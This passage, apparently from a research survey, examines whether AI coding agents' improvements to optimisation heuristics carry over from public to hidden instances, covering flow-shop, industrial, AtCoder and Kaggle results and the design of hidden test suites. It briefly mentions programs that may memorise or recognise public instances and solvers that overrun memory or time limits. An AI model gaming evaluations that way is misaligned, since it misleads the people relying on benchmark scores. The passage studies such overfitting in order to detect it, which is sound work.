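On the flow shop problem, the starting solver was an iterated greedy program, which repeatedly removes a few jobs from the order and puts each one back where it worsens the schedule least. The agents reduced its gap by 45% to 67% on the public instances and by 48% to 78% on the 180 larger ones, so the relative improvement was no smaller on the larger instances.

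The raw gaps overstate how well the agents' solvers handle larger instances. Every agent's gap was smaller on the held-out instances than on the public ones, but the unmodified starting solver's gap also fell, from 3.00% to 2.05%. The held-out runs allowed twice as much time for each job on each machine, and the records for the larger instances may be easier to approach.

The changes help explain why the gains lasted. Codex made the number of removed jobs adapt during the search and reserved the end of the time budget for a more intensive search. Kimi-code chose which jobs to remove by looking at the critical path, the chain of operations that determines when the last job finishes. Neither change depends on whether an instance has 200 jobs or 800. There was also far more room for improvement, so the gains could shrink a little through luck or a shift in the instances and still be useful.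 The public improvements were 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points, averaged over 60 instances with ten runs each, whereas on the travelling-salesman problem the agents' public lead over the solver with 100 tours was never more than 0.02 points.

The agents' ranking was less stable than their gains. Codex rose from third on the public instances to second on the held-out ones, swapping places with Kimi-code. Zcode led overall and in 12 of the 18 combinations of job and machine numbers. Kimi-code led in four groups with many jobs and 20 machines, and Codex led in the groups with 700 or 800 jobs and 40 machines. A user who knows the size of their factory would do better to look at the results for the matching group than at the average.

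Restricting the search did not improve transfer here. ReEvo, a fixed procedure that could rewrite only the step that removes jobs, reduced the starting gap by about 6% on both sets. OpenEvolve, which could change the whole program, reduced it by 54% and 56%.

### Three industrial problems

The starting solver for glass cutting came from the champion's program in the 2018 contest, so there was little waste left to remove. Zcode had the best public result, 0.10 percentage points below the starting solver, but its held-out gain was only 0.03 points. Kimi-code gained only 0.04 points on the public instances but 0.16 on the held-out ones, where its solver did better on 13 and tied on two. OpenEvolve ended its search by selecting the original program, so it had no public gain that could shrink on the held-out instances.

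There are only 15 instances in each set, so some of the reshuffling could simply reflect which instances happened to be in each.

Zcode's solver exceeded the memory limit in 15 of its 45 held-out runs, while the solvers of Kimi-code and DeepSeek Harness never did. Lv and colleagues therefore don't count Zcode's lower waste as an improvement within the common limits. The starting solver explores a tree of partial cutting plans. If Zcode's version stores more of that tree as it runs, it could stay within the memory limit for 15 minutes but exceed it under a time limit four times as long, though the study does not trace the cause. All the cutting plans were valid, so a test that looked only at the plans would have missed the memory overruns.

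On grid maintenance, the solvers written by Zcode and DeepSeek Harness returned valid schedules in all 45 public runs, but in only 38 and 34 of the 45 held-out runs. Overfitting to the public instances may not explain this drop, because the starting solver fell further, from 39 valid runs to 24, even though the time limit was the same.

On six of the 15 held-out instances, the starting solver and every improved version produced a valid schedule every time. All the improved solvers' failures were on the other nine, where the starting solver had also failed at least once. So the agents partly fixed an existing weakness and apparently did not add a new one. The instances were solvable, since solvers that the same agents wrote from scratch returned valid schedules in 134 of 135 held-out runs.

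Succeeding on all 15 public instances is weak evidence that a solver is reliable. Even if the held-out instances had come from the same source, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Zcode and DeepSeek Harness each failed at least once on five of the 15 held-out instances.

On the six instances that every solver always handled, the agents' versions reduced the risk score by 1.0% to 1.2%, more than the 0.3% to 0.5% on the comparable public instances. This gain is hard to interpret because these six instances are probably the easier ones. The agents' versions also used about three times as much processor time, since they ran with four threads and the starting solver with one. Lv and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as not strictly controlled.

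Truck loading comes closest to a fair test of transfer. The time limits were the same for both sets, and 13 of the 15 families of held-out instances also appear among the public ones, with different data. The public set was larger too, with 50 instances. The gains over the starting solver, in percentage points, were these:

| Agent | Public gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-code | 0.96 | 0.71 |
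| DeepSeek Harness | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Zcode | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Two of the three gains hardly changed. Kimi-code lost about a quarter of its gain but was still far ahead, with an average cost below the best results recorded in the contest's final. Selection inflation may explain part of the loss, but the starting solver's gap was also smaller on the held-out instances, leaving less to improve.

Kimi-code succeeded partly by making better use of the machine. Its solver used about six times as much recorded processor time as the starting solver, within the same limits on time and processors. This is a legitimate improvement and should carry over well to new instances, where extra computation helps as much as it does on old ones.

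Kimi-code raised the number of valid runs from 271 to 299 out of 315, mostly by solving instances on which the starting solver always failed. But on seven instances that the starting solver had solved every time, Kimi-code's version failed in one run out of three, which the total doesn't show. A company that already relied on the starting solver might care more about those seven instances than about the average cost.

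### Solvers written from scratch

In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues gave three of the agents the same problems without a solver to start from. Public and held-out results mostly differed only slightly, including for solvers that performed poorly.

On glass cutting, the agents' programs wasted between 19% and 27% of the glass on both the public and held-out sets, compared with 5% to 6% for the champion's. On truck loading, they returned a valid plan in all 315 held-out runs, which the starting solver of the first experiment did not, but on the instances that every solver handled, their costs were 22% to 63% above the contest reference. On the travelling-salesman problem, the agents ranked in the same order on both sets. The best gap rose only from 0.39% to 0.40%, but this was nearly 30 times the held-out gap of the solver with 100 tours. A stable score is therefore a sign that the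 public result was reliable, but the solver may still not be worth using.

The flow shop was the exception in solution quality, because all three programs beat the recorded best values on average, with held-out gaps of −0.22% for Kimi-code, −0.45% for Zcode and −0.46% for DeepSeek Harness. This order reversed the one on the public instances, where Kimi-code was first and DeepSeek Harness last. The agents that received an iterated greedy solver to improve did worse than these three programs, so the solver may have held them back.

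Kimi-code's program also overran its time limit by more than a second in 279 of the 1,800 held-out runs, which it never did on the public instances. The longest overrun was under six seconds in runs of at least six minutes, so the extra time can hardly have affected the scores. However, a contest with a strict cut-off might have rejected those runs.

### From one record attempt to a family of instances

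Albrecht and colleagues instead had their agents try to beat the best published schedule for one named instance. The researchers then tested the resulting solver, unchanged, on related instances.

The named instance is a job shop, in which each job visits the machines in its own order. It has 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations, and the best published schedule took 533,080 time units. Anthropic's agent Claude Code worked on it in sixteen sessions without human help. The best session produced a schedule of 527,000 in under two hours, and its solver later found one of 525,515. No schedule can take less than 522,298, the length of the longest job.

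The session succeeded after it changed the question. Four solvers that tried to shorten the schedule directly had made almost no progress. The agent then fixed a target finishing time and asked whether any schedule could meet it:

1. Every job has some slack, which is the target minus the time the job would need without waiting.
2. Each operation may start later than it would in an uninterrupted job, but by no more than this slack. Every job then finishes by the target.
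3. The only remaining faults are clashes, where two operations need the same machine at once. The search shifts clashing operations until there are none.
4. It then lowers the target and tries again.

This works because the instance is unusual. A typical machine is in use only about a tenth of the time, so clashes are rare, and no job spends more than about 9% of the time waiting, so there is little slack. A solver built on these features might have been useless on other instances.

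In 30-minute runs on one processor core, the unchanged solver beat the best published schedule on the instance it was written for and on the other nine of the same size and type. On two of the ten, it reached the lower bound, which proves those schedules optimal. Counting the best of three runs on each instance, its schedules averaged 0.64% above the lower bound on the nine new instances, compared with 0.71% on the original one. IBM's CP Optimizer, a commercial solver, ended 3.7% to 5.8% above the bound with the same computing time.

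This is a very clear case of successful transfer from a single public instance, even though the solver came from the best of 16 sessions, a choice that could have favoured a lucky one. As with the long Weibull lists in bin packing, one instance with 100,000 operations contains a lot of evidence, and the solver exploits a feature common to the whole family.

The solver for flexible job shops, where an operation can run on any of several machines, also performed well beyond the instances used to develop it. An agent wrote it while working on three instances, and Albrecht and colleagues then ran it on all 60 in the collection. After two minutes per instance, its schedules were on average 0.60% longer than the best known, compared with 1.42% for CP Optimizer. Counting some longer runs, it improved the best-known schedule on 11 of the 32 unsolved instances, ten of which were not used in its development.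 Each figure comes from a single run per instance, so a difference of one or two time units means little.

The solver for factories with transport robots had more mixed results. The agent had developed it mainly on one large instance in which the two robots are never idle. On ten small instances, it found the optimum in 48 of 50 short runs. On ten medium ones, it reached the optimum on four and ended 0.5% to 2.3% above the best value on the other six. Albrecht and colleagues traced these gaps to the annealing temperature, a constant that controls how readily the search accepts a temporarily worse schedule. Its final values suited instances with short processing times but were too low for the medium ones, where processing takes much longer than transport. Adjusting the constant might have narrowed the gaps, but the researchers left it alone because they wanted to test the unchanged program.

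### Benchmarks that report only the hidden score

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is one of several benchmarks that test how well language models write optimisation programs. It contains 36 types of problem, mainly from the OR-Library, with 6,482 test instances. For each problem, the agent receives a description and a development set. It can submit programs and see their scores on the development set, but it can't see the test instances or the scoring code. After a limited number of steps, its final program is run on the test set. A solution that matches the best known one scores 1, and an invalid solution scores 0.

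With OpenAI's model o3-mini, a single attempt scored 0.57 on the hidden test instances. Writing several programs independently and keeping the one with the best development score gave 0.77. Repeatedly refining the best program so far gave 0.84, as did FunSearch. Human experts with half an hour per problem scored 0.80. These models are now old, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative. Selection inflates the development score, but here it also improved the score on the hidden instances.

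Some of that improvement probably came from discarding broken programs rather than finding better algorithms. The program was valid on every test instance for 36% of problems with a single attempt, 47% with selection and 56% with refinement. The best methods still failed on at least one test instance in more than 40% of the problems, and the human experts did so in 39%. As on the grid-maintenance problem, a program could do well during development and still return something invalid later.

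Sun and colleagues' main results are test scores. These show which method produced the best final program, but without the matching development scores, we cannot calculate how much of each method's apparent progress in development carried over to the test instances.

Lv and colleagues describe two other benchmarks that emphasise comparison with experts. HeuriGym covers nine problems from areas such as chip design and logistics. Models improve complete programs using feedback from running and checking them, and the final index combines the share of valid solutions with their quality relative to an expert's program. FrontierOR has 180 tasks taken from the research literature, allows up to an hour per run, and compares validity, quality and speed with reference programs that use the commercial solver Gurobi. Such measures help a buyer judge whether a program is as good as an expert's. But a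 program can score badly on them without having overfitted, as the glass-cutting solvers written from scratch did, or score well after losing much of its public gain on held-out instances.

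## How far do final rankings move in contests with hidden tests?

Some programming contests rank their entrants twice, first on hidden instances that give feedback during the contest and then on new ones. Comparing the two rankings shows whether a lead depended on the first set. AI systems have won such contests, but only one of their three best-known results has evidence from both rankings. In that contest, the winner and the AI runner-up kept the same order. There is far more data on human entrants in machine-learning contests, where scores on the feedback set and on hidden data hardly differed.

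### How AtCoder ranks programs

The problems in *ALE-Bench* come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC), which the Japanese company AtCoder runs ten to eighteen times a year. Each contest has one new problem and attracts around 1,000 people. In AHC006, for example, the program has two seconds per instance to pick 50 of 1,000 food orders and find a short courier route that reaches each order's restaurant before its customer.

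As Imajuku and colleagues explain, an entrant's program can face up to three kinds of test:

1. AtCoder gives entrants an input generator, so they can create as many instances as they like and score their program on their own computers.
2. When an entrant submits a program, AtCoder runs it on 50 to 300 hidden instances and returns the score. These scores form the provisional ranking.
3. In long contests, which last one or two weeks, AtCoder afterwards runs a system test on a larger set of new hidden instances. This decides the final ranking.

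Short contests last about four hours and have used the provisional ranking as the final one. In AHC006, each entrant's final score was their highest on the 100 hidden instances, so any selection inflation stayed in the result. If scores vary between instances by 5 points, as in the earlier examples, an entrant who submitted ten equally good programs would gain about 0.8 points by luck.

The long-contest rules remove this advantage. For AHC066, held in 2026, AtCoder excluded the provisional inputs from the system test and ran only each entrant's last submission that compiled. Entrants had to commit to a program before anyone scored it on the new instances. They had to wait 30 minutes between submissions, which allows about 480 submissions in a ten-day contest.

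Some places will change even without overfitting. Suppose one program scores half a point higher than another on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across instances. On 50 provisional instances, the worse program comes out ahead about 24% of the time. It almost never does on the 2,000 new instances of the system test, so about a quarter of such pairs would swap places.

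### What a free generator solves

AtCoder gives entrants the generator that produces its hidden instances. An agent can therefore check whether its best program was merely lucky by testing it on 1,000 new instances. Even if the public set is small, the agent can reduce selection inflation as far as its computing time allows.

Computing time can still tightly limit how many instances an agent uses to compare programs. ALE-Agent, which Imajuku and colleagues built for these problems, needed about 10 seconds to score a program on 50 instances, running 13 at once. At that rate, scoring one program on 1,000 instances would take more than three minutes, and scoring 1,000 candidate programs would take about 56 hours. In a four-hour contest, the agent would have to select programs mostly on a small set, but it could re-score the five best on 1,000 fresh instances in about 17 minutes.

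Rare failures are another problem. In AHC006, a single invalid answer reduced the whole submission's score to zero. A program that fails on one instance in 200 has a 78% chance of passing 50 local tests and a 39% chance of failing at least once on the 100 hidden ones.

The generator also defines what counts as a typical instance. In AHC006, it spreads restaurants and customers evenly over a square and redraws any pair that is too close together. Generating more of these instances won't show an agent how its program would perform in a real city, where restaurants cluster.

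### How ALE-Bench reproduces the contests

*ALE-Bench* turns 40 past contests into timed sessions for AI systems. In the public evaluation, a system can score its program any number of times on 50 fixed instances. It can also generate and run its own instances. The private evaluation uses the original contest's instances, happens once and ends the session. Its result determines the system's rank among the people who entered the original contest. A lighter version of the benchmark has ten problems and uses five public instances instead of 50. For long contests, which have thousands of private instances, it keeps only the first tenth.

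AI systems get one attempt, which is slightly harsher than the short contests were on people, who saw their scores on the deciding instances and could submit again.

ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000 programs per problem by repeatedly taking the most promising program so far and having a language model produce 30 successors. It ranked programs by the share of instances with valid answers and then by score, always on the same 50 instances. With the 5-point deviation used above, the best of 1,000 equally good programs would score about 2.3 points too high by chance. The real inflation is probably smaller, because many programs share a parent. The benchmark's headline results come from the private evaluation, so they are free of this inflation, but they don't show how large it was.

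Those results are also out of date. In 2025, ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average performance of 1,879 on the lighter version, which put it in the top 7% of human entrants. Performance is a rating derived from contest rank, and Epoch AI gives its range as roughly 0 to 3,500. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a table compiled from several sources and dated April 2026, has more recent scores for AHC039, one of the short problems.

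| Entrant | Score on AHC039 |
|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 567,503 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,057 |
| Best human | 566,997 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 |
| Second-best human | 557,212 |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 |

SimpleTES and TTT-Discover now beat the best human score on this problem, by 0.09% and 0.01% respectively. These margins are too small to show which program is best. If the gap between two programs typically varied by 1% from one instance to the next, their average difference over 300 instances would have a standard error of about 0.06%. A new set of instances could easily put TTT-Discover behind the human, and perhaps SimpleTES too.

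### Did AI entrants keep their places?

In live contests, AI systems face the same hidden instances as people.

| Contest | AI entrant | Separate final test | Place before it | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | Probably none | – | 1st |
| World Tour Finals 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | Behind the eventual winner | 2nd |
| World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Not known | 1st |

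AHC058 was a four-hour contest about planning production with machines that build other machines. According to Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, the agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place in the provisional standings. It then competed for the lead with a human entrant, yosupo, regained first place about half an hour later and finished ahead of all 804 human participants.

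AtCoder probably never ran ALE-Agent's first-place AHC058 entry on a second set of instances. AtCoder's rules for AHC057 and AHC059 mention no system test. If AHC058 followed the same rules, the provisional ranking was final and ALE-Agent could not have dropped.

There was also little opportunity to overfit to the hidden instances. AHC057 required five minutes between submissions, so ALE-Agent could have submitted about 25 programs in the remaining two hours. It did most of its search outside these submissions, using 4,773 calls to language models. Choosing the best of 25 equally good programs would add about 0.6 points by luck if AtCoder used 300 hidden instances, or 1.4 if it used 50. Whether that could have decided the contest depends on ALE-Agent's margin over yosupo. This was ALE-Agent's first win, and its rating across contests ranked 66th among active users, so it did better than usual.

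At the 2025 World Tour Finals, twelve of the best human competitors and an OpenAI model worked on one problem for ten hours. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* provided for a system test that would run only the last submission, on a larger set of new inputs. The model led for most of the contest before Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Both were still improving their programs at the time, so the change of lead is not evidence of overfitting.

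Psyho led the provisional results and kept the lead in the official results after the system test, according to Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Psyho and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model. We don't have the provisional scores, so we can't tell whether the system test narrowed or widened the gap.

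OpenAI won the 2026 final by a clear margin, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Psyho's estimate that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* again required a system test on separate inputs, but we have no provisional standings to compare with the final ones. Even if OpenAI was first in both, this would be weak evidence about overfitting, because an entrant so far ahead could lose much of its score and still win.

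### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

The largest comparison of this kind covers human entrants on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants predict labels for a test set, such as whether a customer will buy a product. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into a public and a private part and does not reveal which examples are in which. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their score on the public part. Their score on the private part decides the final ranking.

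*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The public and private test sets are usually split at random, so distribution shift rarely complicates the comparison. If entrants had overfitted, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

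Overfitting to the public part of the test data was rare. In 33 of the 34 contests scored on accuracy, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. The most popular contest had 35,247 submissions and still showed no large effect. The top 10% of submissions had adapted most to the public part. Among these, public and private scores differed noticeably in two of the four most popular contests, by about one percentage point, but in one of those two the private scores were higher.

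In a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would suggest, especially among the top submissions. But with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many entrants probably used the same software and made similar errors. Some overfitting may well have occurred, but it was too small to change what one would conclude from these contests.

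Five accuracy contests had much larger average gaps, and each had an unusual test set. One had only 90 public examples, and two others had 100 and 209 private examples. In another, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random samples from the same source. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a firm recommendation would need more research.

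They deliberately did not study changes in rank. When many entrants have nearly equal scores, small random differences can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. Their findings therefore show the size of the public advantage but not how many places a typical entrant moved.

### Do the Kaggle results apply to heuristics?

A heuristic contest can reach similar precision with far fewer instances than the minimum of 10,000 examples for Kaggle contests, because its scores can vary less from one instance to the next. Each Kaggle example is either right or wrong, which gives a standard deviation of up to 50 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging 10,000 of them leaves a standard error of up to 0.5 points. A packing or routing instance combines many decisions into one score. If the standard deviation between instances is 5 points, the standard error is 0.5 points with 100 instances, 0.7 with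 50 and 1.6 with ten.

However, precision to half a point may not be enough, because the best programs on AHC039 differed by far less than 1%. Related instances also add less information than independent ones. We may learn little more about a fourth factory from fifty schedules at three others than we learn about an eighth person from seven people's brain recordings.

AI agents also usually receive more detailed feedback than Kaggle entrants, who see one public score per submission and no public labels. Gallego's limit on inflation grows with the amount of feedback, so comparing the two groups by number of submissions alone would understate the difference.

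The number of attempts also matters. The 35,247 submissions in the largest Kaggle contest came from many teams, whereas ALE-Agent alone wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and used the scores of earlier programs to write each new one. The Kaggle results show that long public competition doesn't always produce large overfitting, but those contests had big test sets and limited feedback, so the results don't justify trusting an agent's score on ten public instances.

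### Releasing instances in stages

The three industrial problems on which Lv and colleagues tested coding agents come from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge. Companies supply the challenge's data, so there is no free instance generator, and the organisers release instances in stages instead. In recent editions, teams received one set for an early round and further sets as the contest continued. The organisers kept the last set, called X, hidden until they ran the final programs.

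Each release lets teams test on instances they have not tuned for and then fix whatever fails. After those fixes, they have tuned for that set too, and only X can still measure performance on unseen instances. We have no figures on how far teams' rankings moved between the released sets and X.

With synthetic data, organisers can create the final instances after submissions close, as the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026 does on the contest platform AIcrowd. Its instances are small neural networks with random initial values, and entrants write programs that analyse them using a limited number of arithmetic operations. During the first phase, the organisers ran every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks.

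In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a post on the contest's forum, the entrant marius_binner asked whether programs could overfit to the public networks, and pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This pattern would be very unlikely by chance and suggests, but doesn't prove, that the program recognised the public networks.

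The organisers replied that neither set would decide the prizes. Each team can choose up to two submissions, which the organisers run on networks generated from new, secret seeds. These networks have the same range of sizes and the same budget, so a drop in score should not come from a distribution shift. The organisers will set the number of networks once they know which submissions are eligible, so that they can reliably separate close competitors. If a team doesn't choose, the organisers use its two highest entries on the public leaderboard, which are also the most likely to have benefited from luck.

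Entrants also reported faults in the software that counts operations, and testing on fresh networks would not correct these. The organisers therefore planned to repair the software and re-score the affected submissions before teams made their choices for the second phase. The forum thread does not include the re-scoring results, so we do not know how many places the suspicious submission, or any other, lost.

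## How should a hidden suite be built, and how should its result be read?

A hidden suite should contain at least two sets of instances, one from the same source as the public instances and one that differs from them in a known way. Evaluators should run both the starting program and the final program on each set. Without the starting program's scores, they can't tell whether a drop comes from the search or from harder instances.

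### What each hidden set can show

Fresh instances from the same source as the public ones test whether a program's public gain was real. The simplest way to get them is to run the same generator with new random seeds. A program that won by luck, or that stores answers to particular public instances, loses its advantage on the fresh ones. But they don't expose a program that relies on a feature shared by every instance from the source. For example, if every instance the generator produces has 20 machines, a flow-shop program with a special branch for 20 machines will keep its full gain.

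Larger instances show whether the method still works when there is more to search. A fixed time limit suits a user who needs an answer in ten minutes whatever the size, but a poor result may then be due to the instance's size or to a shortage of time. A limit that grows with the instance removes most of that shortage.

Instances with a different structure, such as a factory with one slow machine or cities that form clusters, test whether a heuristic relies on assumptions that hold in the public instances. Each such change needs its own set of instances. Lv and colleagues changed several things at once on the travelling-salesman problem, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed to Codex's drop in performance.

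A company with real data usually has no generator, and may set aside a random part of its files instead. This fails if the files are near-copies of each other. *From benchmarking optimization heuristics to dynamic algorithm configuration* (Vermetten, 2025) describes the problem for BBOB, a standard collection of 24 mathematical functions with many variants of each. Researchers use BBOB to train programs that pick the best optimiser for a new function. If variants of every function appear in both the training set and the test set, the test is likely to overestimate performance, because the variants are very similar. Results tend to be much poorer when a whole function is withheld from training.

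In a factory, schedules from neighbouring days may contain nearly the same jobs, so withholding whole weeks is safer than withholding single days. Withholding a whole plant separates the hidden instances further from the public ones, and partly tests for distribution shift.

### Separating luck from shift

Suppose an agent has improved a routing program. We score the starting program and the final one on the public set P, on a fresh set F from the same source, and on a shifted set H with more cities.

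| | Public set P | Fresh set F | Shifted set H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program's gap | 6.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Final program's gap | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Gain | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |

The final program's gap rises by three points between P and H, and the starting program's gap rises by one. The search did not choose the starting program for its score on P, so that one point reflects harder instances in H, and only the other two can be attributed to the search.

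The other two points are a real loss of advantage. P and F come from the same source, so the point of gain lost between them is selection inflation. F and H differ in the number of cities, so the point lost between them is distribution shift. The remaining two points of gain transferred. This breakdown follows the one Recht and colleagues used for image classifiers, but applies it to gains over a starting program.

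The example treats every average as exact. In practice, a large fresh set can measure the true gain precisely, but the public set is still small. With 20 public instances and a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured gain of an unselected program would typically be off by about 1.1 points in either direction. A one-point drop in a single search therefore shows how much P overstated the gain, but does not prove that selection caused the overstatement. Repeating the search with several different public sets would help, because selection tends to raise the public gain, while chance is equally likely to raise or lower it.

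The starting program also must not have been tuned on the same public library. If it was, its gap on P is already too low, and the agent's selection inflation will look smaller than it is.

Fresh instances have no record, so the tester has to produce one, for instance by running the best available solver for much longer than the time limit. An error in the record affects gains far less than gaps. If the record is 1% too high, the two gaps on F fall from 6.2% and 3.2% to about 5.1% and 2.2%, but the gain only falls from 3.00 to 2.97 points.

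Gains from luck and gains from stored answers both disappear on F, so the arithmetic also can't be used to tell them apart, and somebody has to read the code. Gallego recommends a text search for conditions that test the value of a setting. This search would have flagged every explicit branch in the GPU audit before any hidden run, but it would have missed the carry-less multiplication kernel, which had no new branch.

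### How many instances are enough?

Each program should run on the same hidden instances, so that we can subtract one score from the other instance by instance. This paired difference cancels the difficulty that both programs share. Let s be its standard deviation from one instance to the next, and δ the smallest average difference that would matter to the user. The number of instances needed is about

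N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/δ)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good programs have a 5% chance of appearing to differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a true difference of δ has an 80% chance of being detected. For a one-point difference and a standard deviation of 5 points, N is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5², or 196.

| Smallest difference that matters | s = 2 points | s = 5 points | s = 10 points |
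|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 125 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 1 point | 31 | 196 | 784 |
| 2 points | 8 | 49 | 196 |

An exact calculation, which allows for having to estimate s from the same data, adds about two instances to each figure.

Pairing, which means testing both programs on the same instances, greatly reduces the number of instances needed. If each program's score varied by 15 points between instances, mostly because some instances are harder for both, testing the programs on separate sets would take about 3,500 instances for each.

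Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, advise choosing δ before the experiment, partly because a test on a very large suite will show a statistically significant difference between almost any two programs, even if the difference is too small to matter in practice. Small suites can miss differences large enough to matter. With 15 instances, the size of the held-out sets for two of Lv and colleagues' industrial problems, a test has 80% power only for differences of nearly 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is about 4 points if s is 5.

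Comparing the gain on F with the gain on H takes more instances because the two sets share none. Detecting a one-point loss from distribution shift with the same power would take about 392 instances in each set. With only 50 in each, a tester can detect a collapse but not the one-point losses in the worked example.

The value of s is unknown at the start. The public instances provide an estimate, since both programs have already run on them. This estimate may be too low because the agent has probably spent its time fixing the public instances on which its program did badly.

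### Why extra seeds do not replace extra instances

It is often easier to run a program ten times on each instance than to find ten times as many instances. But extra runs average out only the random part of the paired difference. Suppose that part has a standard deviation of 3 points and the lasting part 4, the same split as in the earlier example of repeated runs. With R runs of each program on each of N instances, the standard error of the average difference is √((4² + 3²/R)/N). Here are three ways to spend 200 runs per program:

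| Instances | Runs per instance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.35 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0.92 points |
| 5 | 40 | 1.80 points |

Ten runs per instance would reduce the number of instances needed from 196 to about 133 but raise the total number of runs from 196 to 1,330. Even with unlimited runs per instance, the suite would still need about 125 instances.

An analyst who treats ten runs on each of 20 instances as 200 independent results will report a standard error of about 0.35 points when the true one is 0.92. Campelo and Takahashi call this pseudoreplication. They also cite Mauro Birattari's result that, to estimate average performance over a class of problems with a fixed budget, it is best to use as many instances as possible and run once on each.

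A single run on an instance gives very little information about how a program behaves on that instance. Repeated runs are worth the extra computing time when the aim is to find unreliable behaviour, such as a program that returns an invalid schedule one time in ten, or when a company has only 20 suitable instances. When two programs are compared and one's results vary twice as much as the other's, Campelo and Takahashi's method runs the more variable program about twice as many times.

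### What the score should include

A hidden test that checks only validity misses most of the failures in Gallego's audit. In eight of the nine wins that failed because of tuning to a branch or context, the kernel gave correct output on the hidden setting but ran slower than the starting kernel. So the hidden score has to measure the same quantity the search improved.

Failed runs need a score too, because leaving them out of the average can make a program look better than it is. Suppose a program has a gap of 2% on nine instances and 12% on a tenth, for an average of 3%. Another version crashes on the tenth instance, and its average over the instances it solved is 2%. If the user would fall back on an older program after a crash, that program's result can serve as the score for the failed run. Otherwise the tester has to choose a penalty before seeing the results, and report the number of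 failures separately.

The size of the penalty can change the ranking. Chen and Sun examined SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents make existing software faster. Its scoring rule penalises very slow results so heavily that a submission's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of its score weight. When Chen and Sun limited the penalty, six of the eight submissions they compared changed rank.

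Software outside the program should enforce the same time and memory limits as in actual use. The type of machine also matters. Chen and Sun re-ran the human-written reference improvements from three such benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 still met the benchmark's own standard for a real speed-up in every run. The median improvement was 0.03%, while running times typically varied by 1.41 percentage points between repetitions. In the other two benchmarks, most reference improvements were far larger than the timing noise.

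A program can improve on average and still do worse on many instances. If the paired differences are roughly normal, with an average gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, the final program does worse than the starting one on about a third of the instances. A report should give this share, along with the average over the worst 5% of instances. A firm whose drivers have to finish every route by six o'clock may care more about the average over the worst 5% than about the overall average.

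The reference solver needs sensible settings. On the travelling-salesman problem, changing one setting of the starting solver was enough to match or beat every agent on the held-out instances. *Challenges in Benchmarking Optimization Heuristics*, by Auger, Bosman and colleagues, includes a preliminary list of minimum requirements for comparisons, which a working group drew up at a 2023 seminar. One requirement is that researchers tune the baselines in the same way as the new program, on the same instances and with the same effort. When a coding agent wrote the new program, this means giving an automatic tuner the public instances and as much processor time as the agent used. If the tuned reference does as well as the agent's program on F, the user has little reason to adopt the new code.

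### Choosing varied instances

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compares most experiments on heuristics to track meets. They show which program won, but the programs differ in so many ways that nobody can tell why. The usual benchmark collections are also biased. A new set of problems tends to appear in a paper about an algorithm that does well on them, because otherwise the paper would probably not have been published. Later algorithms must then do well on the same problems to get published, until "problems begin to design algorithms", as Hooker puts it. An AI agent that improves its code on such a collection speeds up this process.

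Hooker's alternative is a controlled experiment. The tester lists the properties that might affect performance, chooses a few levels for each, and generates a group of instances for every combination. A flow-shop suite could have 100 or 400 jobs, even or uneven workloads, and short or long time limits. With 25 instances in each of the eight groups, the suite has 200 instances. All 200 are used to measure the effect of each property, with 100 at each level. If s is 5 points, the suite can detect a change of about 2 points in the gain. The design can also reveal when properties cause trouble only in combination. For example, a program may perform well with 400 jobs or with uneven workloads, but poorly with both.

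These groups are meant to ensure that the important properties occur at all. They do not have to resemble real life on average, and Hooker argues that random generation cannot produce realistic problems anyway. In the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, random problems are nearly all hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. Some structures that are common in practice almost never arise at random, so a tester has to build them in. To estimate the gain a particular user can expect, the tester would then weight each group by how often that user meets such instances.

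Hooker leaves the choice of properties largely to the researcher's intuition. Instance space analysis is a more systematic way to find them. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe it as a repeated procedure:

1. Researchers collect instances from many sources and run several different algorithms on them.
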